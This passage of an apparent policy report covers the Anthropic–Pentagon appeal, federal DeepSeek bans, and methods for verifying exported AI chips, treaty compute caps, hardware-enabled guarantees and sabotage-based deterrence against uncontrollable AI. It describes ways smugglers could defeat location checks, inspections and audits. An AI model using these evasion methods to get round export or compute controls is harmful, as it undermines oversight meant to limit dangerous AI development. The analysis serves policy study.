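On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argues that the Secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

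Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Three cases are little basis for a forecast, especially without a count of the rulings the court let stand. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The two decisions concern different laws, so both can remain in force, and the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out.

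### Everyone the bans leave out

The DHS order does not cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). A civil servant can still use DeepSeek at home, and banks, hospitals and foreign ministries can still use it too. Some private companies may drop it anyway, because a contractor may find it cheaper to remove a product everywhere than to keep it out of government work alone.

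Losing federal customers also does not stop DeepSeek from developing its models or learning from American ones. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The companies had allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. A ban on government purchases cannot prevent this, because DeepSeek is the customer in these exchanges.

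If a model is dangerous in itself, a ban on government purchase can help by reducing the number of government systems the model is connected to, but only if officials recognise the danger beforehand. The ban would not stop other people from running the model, or the model from running without a customer.

### Buying on conditions

Governments can also use their purchases to improve AI systems by refusing to buy a model unless its developer has tested it for dangerous behaviour, protected its weights from theft and agreed to report serious failures. Supporters expect other customers to benefit too, because they think a developer would rather maintain one safe product for everyone than a separate, less safe version for customers outside government.

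In section 1512 of the 2026 defence act, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems that deals with jailbreaks, unauthorised access and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), according to Legis1. Section 1533 requires a department-wide framework for assessing models by June 2027, with standards for performance, testing and security, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Civilian purchasing has moved more slowly. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, drafted a clause on data rights and safeguards for AI but did not list it among the changes planned for June 2026, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

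Some conditions on government purchases also benefit a developer's other customers. A requirement to protect model weights better does so because the same weights serve all customers. Requirements to store government data in the United States or keep detailed logs for one agency need not affect anyone else. Even safeguards against misuse can differ by customer, as they do between Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

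Conditions also influence only suppliers that want the contract. The US government has excluded DeepSeek, so it cannot offer the company federal business in return for better safeguards, even though DeepSeek's weights remain available to the public. A government may also use its buying power to ask for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, even though the contract was worth $200 million.

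## How can exported chips and their users be checked?

A government can usually find out what its own agencies have bought, but it is much harder to find out what happened to a chip that a reseller in Malaysia sold two years ago. Avellar and Grunewald compared ways to find out where a chip is, who is using it and for what.

The paper covers only methods that the United States could implement within about a year. It rates how reliably each would catch three kinds of evader: well-funded buyers with links to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers whose whole business is supplying barred customers.

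| Question | Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Timing the chip's reply to a trusted server | High | Works only while the chip is running and connected |
| Where is the chip? | Random requests to send chips back | High | Needs a register of chips and trained staff to receive them |
| Where is the chip? | On-site inspection | High | Expensive, and owners can stage a scene |
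| Where is the chip? | Fixed cameras or guided video tours | Medium | Owners can fake the video |
| Where is the chip? | Tracing shipping documents | Low | Smugglers can forge the documents |
| Who is using it? | Deeper checks on customers | Medium | Stops at the sale, and can miss hidden owners |
| Who is using it? | Audits of those checks | Medium | Exporters may leave customers out of their reports |
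| For what? | Audits of the computing power that a cloud provider supplies | Medium | Customers can split their work among providers |
| For what? | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low | A front company can have a plausible business |

A "high" rating means all of these evaders would find the method difficult to beat. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, without testing the methods, and describe ways around even those they rate highest. They would combine several methods, with a cheap check running continuously and inspectors following up anything suspicious.

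### Timing a chip's reply

A delay-based location check relies on a secret key that is different for every chip, and advanced AI chips already contain one. Nvidia puts the key on the same piece of silicon as the processor, according to an engineer quoted by Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

The check begins when a trusted "landmark" server, whose location the regulator knows, sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip uses the number and its key to calculate a reply that nobody without the key could produce, and sends it back. The server confirms that the reply is correct, which proves that this particular chip answered, and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare the reply in advance.

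No signal in a glass fibre travels faster than about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank where Grunewald works, turns this into a simple limit:

D = 200 × T

D is the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server in kilometres, and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. If the whole exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in mainland China would be more than 2,000 kilometres away and would need at least 20 milliseconds to respond, so a chip that responds in 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China.

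Chips close to China have to respond faster. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 kilometres from Seoul, so a chip in Seoul has to respond to a landmark server in Seoul in less than 6 milliseconds to show that it is not in Qingdao. IAPS expects that regions far from any restricted country, such as South America or Western Europe, would need only several landmarks each, while parts of East Asia would need one for every large city.

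Real networks are slower than this arithmetic assumes, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. A slow reply therefore shows only that the chip may be far away.

A cautious regulator might calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case the owner uses radio or satellite links. No signal can travel faster, but a 10-millisecond round trip would allow a distance of 1,500 kilometres, and more owners who follow the rules would be unable to prove where their chips are. After some experiments with real network times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. The regulator could instead assume a lower speed that allows for ordinary congestion, but a smuggler with an unusually fast private line might then be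 able to pass the check from outside the permitted area.

Satellite navigation would give a more precise position, but GPS signals often don't get through data centre walls, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that can fake them.

### Delays, stolen keys and silent chips

An owner can easily delay a chip's replies. This can't make a chip in China appear to be near a server in Singapore, because only a fast reply shows that a chip is close, but it can make a smuggled chip look like a legally held one with a poor connection. IAPS suggests a firm time limit, after which the regulator treats the chip's location as unproven, whatever the reason for the delay.

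Added delay does more harm if the regulator combines response times from several servers to estimate a chip's location, because slowing some replies more than others can shift the estimate. Mulligan reports the counterargument that such tampering would probably attract attention by producing a suspiciously large area of possible locations, in extreme cases the whole globe.

Stolen keys are a more serious problem. If somebody extracts the key from a chip, another computer in the permitted country can use it to answer the server correctly and on time while the chip is used in China. Extracting a key takes highly specialised tools, so a state would be better placed to do it than a broker. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each chip by the characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 per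 cent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

An attacker could also take over the landmark servers and make them report false times. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, partly because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest in checking its own customers.

The method can't detect chips that are switched off, including those still in their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald note that it would miss any diversion between export and installation, which is when much smuggling happens, according to Transformer. If a shell company sends a chip straight on to China, the chip may never run in the country where its buyer said it would be.

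Such a chip would never report, and a regulator could treat the missing report as evidence only if it expected one. It would need a register of each chip's owner, intended location and check-in deadline. No such register exists. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require a notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would supply most of the entries. Under CSET's proposal, a single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it is resold or transferred.

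### What the timing checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that writing the chip software would cost under $1 million and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server figure matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. A regulator could save money by renting capacity from existing cloud companies, as was done in a demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100.

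Even $12.5 million is only about a tenth of the price of one smuggled order of 2,400 H100s that journalists uncovered. But the estimates leave out the cost of investigating failed checks, which could be the larger expense if chips held by compliant users often fail. CSET calls the cost of a complete system "feasible but non-trivial".

Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. His team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. The team still wants inspections to follow up on leads from the timing checks. Feldgoise also said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost and risk would deter.

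### Asking for the chips back

BIS could also pick chips at random from a register and tell their owners to send them in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner in Kuala Lumpur whose chip is in Shenzhen would struggle to get it back in time. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

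The method works because a small random sample can reveal a lot. Let f be the fraction of an owner's chips that have gone missing and n the number of requests. Each request has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is still there, so the chance that at least one request lands on a missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, a regulator who makes 60 requests has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. That chance is almost the same whether the owner has 10,000 chips or 100,000. But it falls to 45 per cent if only 1 per cent of the chips are missing, and the regulator would then need about 300 requests to get back to 95 per cent.

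The method is therefore best at catching front companies that send most of what they buy to China. An owner that has diverted half of its chips has only about a 3 per cent chance of satisfying five requests. But the requests have to concentrate on particular owners, because a small smuggler could go unnoticed for years if BIS drew its sample from all exported chips.

Inspections look tolerable for honest owners. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. BIS could lend owners a substitute while it examined the chip it had requested. But embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

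They rate this method as highly as the timing check, while CSET's researchers concluded that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. The disagreement matters because the formula assumes an owner cannot pass off one chip as another. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a smuggler could move a serial number onto a different chip or send a replica. Switching on each returned chip and testing its secret key would catch most such tricks, but would require more equipment and skill than embassies normally have.

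### Inspectors and cameras

On a site visit, inspectors normally check the serial numbers of only a random sample of chips against the export records. Because dummy servers were allegedly used in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald say inspectors should also test whether the machines work and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. Inspectors should check people's credentials too, since prosecutors say one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

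Inspectors also need to know which chips they should find. BIS's records show what exporters have shipped to a customer over time, but not what the customer has now. Most owners do not have to keep an inventory for BIS. Data centres with Validated End User status, a special authorisation, already have to keep one and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest BIS could extend this duty to others.

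Checking by video is cheaper. A data centre can install fixed cameras, as nuclear sites do for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or its staff can carry a camera around while an auditor tells them where to go. Because software can now generate convincing live video, the auditor should make unpredictable requests, such as asking someone to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

The IAEA's history also shows the limits of visiting only the sites an owner has declared. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because they relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities. Similarly, an inspection of a Malaysian data centre may confirm that 1,000 chips are present without revealing that the same owner has another 1,000 in China.

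### Checking the customer

Exporters now do know-your-customer checks mostly by collecting documents showing that a buyer is not a front for a barred company. For riskier sales, Avellar and Grunewald want them to record the buyer's intended use of the chips and its parent companies, ultimate owners and directors, and to check these names against the government's trade blacklists. Commercial software can search company records for hidden connections, but it can only find what is in its database.

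These checks stop once the sale is complete. They also work badly when a genuine business decides to cheat, as the Southeast Asian firm in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Checking that firm's name and owners might have turned up nothing false. Auditing exporters would help show whether they had asked sensible questions, but an exporter could avoid scrutiny by leaving a suspicious customer out of its reports. BIS would notice the omission only if it compared the reports with shipping records.

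The United States now allows H200s into China, so checks on those chips have to establish who is using them and for what, not whether they are in the country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s under this policy. It warns that the policy's success will depend on credible audits in China, where the United States has little leverage.

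Cloud providers are in a better position than chip sellers to check users, because they deal with their customers continuously and can cut them off. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The reporting requirement was based on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an older order from Trump's first term, but BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule on either requirement.

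Some narrower duties exist. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Americans who help train an AI model may need a licence if they know it will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction for an organisation based in a country under an American arms embargo. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access also gives data-centre operators abroad a strong reason to find out who owns their customers.

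### Auditing rented computing power

A provider can start checking what customers do with the chips by comparing their stated use with the kind of organization they are. If a biology laboratory suddenly rents thousands of chips, for example, the provider should ask why. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the demand.

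An audit of the provider's records gives firmer evidence about quantity. The auditor uses allocation logs and bills to calculate how much computing each customer has done:

Total operations = peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak actually used × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer who uses 1,000 H100s for 30 days, at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, performs about 10^24 operations. BIS's former control on model weights began at 10^26 operations, 100 times as many. If the provider has not measured what percentage of peak speed the chips reached, the auditor can estimate it from their electricity use.

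A customer can evade a limit of this kind by splitting a job among several providers, none of which sees all of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Providers also can't infer much about the purpose of the work from the total number of operations. Training one model can take as many operations as answering questions from millions of users, and some dangerous projects need relatively few. Avellar and Grunewald accept that some users could get enough computing power for weapons work at home or through smuggling, so they do not consider these audits a main defence against the most determined adversaries.

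### Who would do the checking

BIS has few people to check exported chips and their users. Grunewald and Fist count six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, so each presumably covers several countries, and AI chips are only part of the job. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency's technology as outdated. They think BIS would still be short of resources with the $450 million that the Trump administration requested from Congress for the 2027 fiscal year.

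BIS relies on tips, intelligence, trade data, companies' own disclosures and visits abroad. Feldgoise points out that this system catches smugglers, as the recent indictments show, and that the realistic aim is to break up large smuggling rings. Better location data would help BIS choose which sites to visit, but an officer would still have to spend time on each lead.

Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the routine work to private auditors accredited by BIS. No such accreditation exists yet, and it would need strict rules about who chooses and pays the auditors, because a company that hires its own can look for a lenient one. Prosecutors say one of the Super Micro defendants did this.

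### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The company has also been developing a location check, beginning with its Blackwell generation, based on how long its servers take to communicate with a chip.

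By December 2026 Nvidia was more forthcoming. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

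The software is optional, which limits its usefulness against smugglers. An honest cloud company may install it to manage its machines, but someone planning to smuggle chips to China will leave it off. If most honest owners used it, though, investigators could concentrate on the chips that never reported.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties followed with a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its text unanimously in March 2026. That text would give the Commerce Secretary a year, up from 180 days in the 2025 version, to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips that can reliably show whether they have been illegally diverted. According to CSIS, the original bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence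 of diversion or tampering.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, statements by companies and location signals as possible mechanisms, so a timing check is not required. A smuggler willing to forge a lease will also sign a false statement, so how strong the check is depends heavily on which of these Commerce accepts. Rehman objects that the text mentions "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which would give an owner time to rearrange the evidence. Commerce could correct this when it writes the detailed rules.

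CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, provided it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and then setting a standard after a trial period. CSET judges that only timing checks and physical inspections currently meet all four conditions. Its recommendation would therefore leave companies much less choice than the bill seems to offer.

The text of the annual defence bill containing the Act came out late on 8 December 2026 and still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to the Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026).

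The 2025 text also included a clause against requiring kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. The clause, which the CAIS Action Fund quotes in its defence of the bill, addressed one of the industry's main fears. It also means that the Act, at least in that form, would help the government find a smuggled chip but would not give it a way to disable the chip.

### The industry's objections

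The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him the opposite in private. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but the demonstration on H100s and Nvidia's work on location software support his view that chips can report a rough location. It is less certain that the reports would withstand a determined smuggler, and the association's description of the requirements as "untested" is fair in that respect.

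Critics also worry about security, because any new software that communicates with outside servers gives attackers another target. Some compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a device US officials promoted in the 1990s that had a built-in way for the government to read encrypted messages. Supporters reply that a timing check gives nobody access to the data on the chip, and that owners of consumer devices such as iPhones can already locate them and disable them if stolen. The iPhone comparison is imperfect, because a phone's owner controls that feature, whereas the American government would be checking up on the chip's owner. A program that only answers challenges should add little risk if its makers write it carefully, but they would have to install it on a very large number of valuable machines.

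The commercial objection is that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to the US government. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that the bill risks doing more harm than good. Chinese officials have already used this concern against Nvidia. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned the company in the summer of 2025 over claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them.

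Nvidia's denial probably did not settle the matter for Chinese officials, and a law requiring trackers would give them a better argument. But controlled chips are not supposed to be in China, so the loss of trust matters mainly in other countries. Customers there have few good alternatives as long as Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Reliable checks might also help sales. IAPS argues that they could reduce the need for licence requirements covering whole countries, which would appeal to buyers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where BIS now requires licences. For that to happen, BIS would have to relax its rules for chips whose location can be verified, and it has not promised to do so.

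In reply to the privacy objection, the CAIS Action Fund stresses that the location software would not let anyone see which models a chip is training, what data it is processing or what calculations it is running. A regulator would therefore learn only roughly where the chip is and, with a good register, who owns it. A licensed H100 in Singapore would pass the location check even if it were running a stolen model. A cloud audit could also show how much computing a customer has used. To identify the model, an investigator would need the operator's cooperation, access to the machine, or a different kind of chip that could report or limit what it computes.

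## Could control of chips stop an uncontrollable model from being built?

Chip controls can reduce the number of countries able to train an uncontrollable model, but American controls don't limit the American companies that own the most chips. Preventing such a model would also require limits on those companies, whether voluntary, set by treaty or enforced through the chips themselves.

### Time for safety work

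A company that expects a rival to overtake it has a strong reason to cut its testing short. If the rival can't get enough chips, the company has more time to stop and investigate when a model behaves strangely. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe this as a possible alternative to a treaty. If strong chip controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved the American lead, they argue, the United States could regulate the most advanced development at home without fearing that it would happen elsewhere, at least in the short term. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists "race ahead while slowing opponents" among the alternatives to its own plan, and cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,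 in connection with that strategy.

The lead is useful only if it gives safety research enough time. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate and the three-month lag of the best Chinese open-weight model measure different things, but both are short compared with the decades that Scher and colleagues think safety research might need.

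A lead over China also doesn't give an American company a lead over its domestic rivals. If Anthropic paused, chip controls would not slow OpenAI or Google. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario that would remove this problem, in which the US government takes over the most advanced development and runs it as a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the project's board legal authority to refuse new training runs, and she would require evidence of safety before each stage. She also wants the project's leaders to keep the option of giving up the race. She takes no position on whether the government should create such a project.

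The main objection to chip controls is that they may intensify the race they are meant to ease. A government that cannot buy chips may conclude that its rival is seeking dominance and speed up its own AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues support chip controls, but they warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative was to fall behind. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

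Events in 2025 and 2026 support parts of both arguments. The interruptions to Fable and GPT-5.6 in mid-2026 apparently did not end the United States' lead, but they delayed only the use of finished models. There is more evidence that companies use their time to go faster. Barnett counts the race to automate AI research among the trends that could end governments' ability to restrain AI. The US government has not preserved the lead for safety either, since it now allows H200 sales to China.

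Beijing's restrictions on the H20 chip suggest that China is in a hurry to make its own chips, though it might have been even without the export controls. The controls may also have eased the competitive pressure on American laboratories by slowing Chinese ones, but no American law requires companies to spend the extra time on safety.

### A cap on training

A treaty could restrain the United States and China at once. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one that the two countries would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit is strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

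Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. This limit fits the thresholds fairly well, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24.

Scher and Thiergart explain how two governments that distrust each other could check that both are keeping to such a cap. To locate the chips, each country would first declare its AI data centres, and foreign inspectors would check these much as they would check exported chips. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

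The inspectors then exclude hardware that could not support a large training run, such as most home computers and perhaps very small clusters. The crudest way to deal with the remaining chips is to unplug them. Otherwise, the inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. They could read the code, but a government might regard it as one of its most valuable secrets. A less intrusive method is to have the operator record each job in enough detail for someone to repeat it. The inspectors then rerun short segments in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

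Finally, the inspectors add up the time they have accounted for. Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the inspectors confirm that 7 million were used for permitted work. At 40 per cent of rated speed, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours are enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations. That is too few to break the 10^24 limit in one month, but the operator could break it by training a single model with the unaccounted time from four such months.

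Checking an operator's declared computation is harder in practice because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A job honestly declared as 10^25 operations might actually take 1.5 × 10^25, so a dishonest operator could hide forbidden work in the difference.

### Why training is easier to find than inference

A chip does much the same arithmetic in training and inference, so monitoring a single chip may not reveal which it is being used for. An operator could also disguise training by running it perhaps 20 per cent slower, a delay that a government could easily tolerate.

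The traffic between chips is a better sign of whether they are training a model. In a large training run, groups of chips work on different batches of data and then have to exchange enormous amounts of data to share the resulting corrections to the weights. A group answering users' questions mostly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. The pods could still answer questions, but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart thought governments could do this within a year.

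Limiting connection speeds enough to prevent training may also leave them too slow for images and video. The limits may also stop working as researchers find ways to train over slower connections. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish such methods.

Large clusters are also easier for inspectors to find. A finished model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it, so a treaty that failed to prevent the training would have to cover much smaller clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden data centre can be before investigators can no longer find it. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.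 In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

This is a serious problem for a cap of 10^24. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s would reach it in about three days and 1,000 in about a month. A government could therefore break the treaty with a data centre that satellites would probably miss. The treaty would have to rely on chip records, informants and intelligence agencies, and the records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest but would still be missing about a million.

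Existing export controls keep most chips in a few countries, which would make a treaty easier to verify and mean that fewer governments have to agree to it. But China would have to accept inspections from the United States while the United States is still denying it chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would also give up its lead under their proposed treaty, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign.

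### Chips that refuse forbidden work

Hardware could do some of the inspectors' work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, and a tamper-proof enclosure protects both processors. In the simplest version, the guarantee processor only produces trustworthy reports, for instance that the chip has not been used in a large training run. Other versions could also enforce rules by blocking data for a forbidden job, or by encrypting the chip's messages so that only approved chips can read them.

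One such rule is an expiring licence, a digital permit that a regulator signs for a period of time or an amount of computing. The chip stops when the permit runs out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the device needs a reliable clock, because an owner could otherwise keep an old permit valid by setting the clock back.

A chip that can be disabled remotely runs until it receives an order to stop, so its owner may be able to keep it running by disconnecting it from the network. A disconnected chip with an expiring licence would still stop when the licence ran out. But licences carry a greater risk of accidents, since a fault at the regulator could shut down everyone's AI services, including those of hospitals and banks.

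| Mechanism | Time needed | Chips already sold | Who holds the keys | If someone steals the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | One to two years to develop an add-on unit and about another year to make and fit it; perhaps three to five years to build it into AI chips | Somebody has to find each chip and fit a unit | Each device holds its own; an international body or rival blocs could control the rules | The thief can forge that device's reports |
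| Expiring licence | About two years with an add-on unit; possibly less as a firmware update, with weaker security | Owners can refuse the update | The regulator that signs the permits | The thief can issue permits to barred chips |
| Remote disabling | No separate estimate; a secure version needs similar hardware | Owners can refuse the update or keep the chip offline | Whoever can send the order | The thief can shut down other people's chips |

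The times for add-on units come from Scher and Thiergart, who assume a government would try to defeat the devices. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about firmware, the basic software built into a chip. They point out that chips such as the H100 already have security features that an update could adapt, although they expect this only to reduce smuggling. Scher and colleagues answer that owners could decline to install the update.

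Millions of advanced chips are already in use without any of these devices. An add-on unit could cover them, but inspectors would have to find them first, a difficulty the treaty also faces. Scher and colleagues think waiting for these chips to wear out would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

Governments would also have to trust a device that could switch off their data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could design the device together, or that each could supply its own guarantee processor. In the second case, the chip would work only if both processors gave the same answer. This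 would protect each side from a back door in the other's processor, but it would also let either side stop the chip from working.

Whoever writes the rules has similar power. If one country alone signed the permits, it could stop its rivals' chips in a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring several approvers, or a supermajority, to agree to any change. This would also help protect against key theft, because a thief would have to steal more than one key. But the more governments have to sign, the longer it takes to change a rule when a new danger appears.

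Factories would need watching as well. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. Testing at that rate is useful against someone who needs thousands of chips for training, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

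Even perfect hardware can enforce only rules that people know how to specify. It can count operations and check signatures, but nobody yet knows how to recognise an uncontrollable model from its calculations. Regulators would have to use the size of the training run instead, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

### How much are chips like uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named each buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would confirm that obsolete chips were out of use. The main aim is to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small rogue states. The paper cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests as evidence that chips matter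 to AI much as uranium matters to a bomb.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival superpowers deter each other through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would openly threaten to sabotage any AI project that could dominate it or escape control. It might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb the site only as a last resort. They think fear of sabotage could delay superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and prevent many cases of lost control. Chip controls would support deterrence by keeping large stocks of chips away from governments that might not respond to such threats.

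Unlike export controls, deterrence could restrain an American project as well as a Chinese one. For it to work, a rival state has to discover the project and recognise the danger before training ends. The rival also has to be willing to risk a war, and the country running the project has to believe the rival would take that risk.

Chips are harder to control than uranium, partly because uranium is radioactive, while a rack of AI chips looks from a distance like any other computer equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, but the test Koopmanschap and Barten describe supports this only for large ones.

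The bigger difference is that weights are easy to copy. Inspectors can weigh the uranium a country hands over, but a country that gives up its chips may keep a copy of every model it trained on them and later run the models on a few hidden or rented chips. Barnett notes that an ordinary run already leaves copies on many machines, because developers save the weights repeatedly during training. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves consider it implausible to protect weights from the most capable states. A government that stole a rival's dangerous model to study it would create another copy to guard.

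The nuclear comparison therefore works best before training begins, while a developer still needs a large, countable stock of chips. Even then it is imperfect, because the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a given bomb design stays the same.

### A limit that loses its force

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that cost $1 million would cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two.

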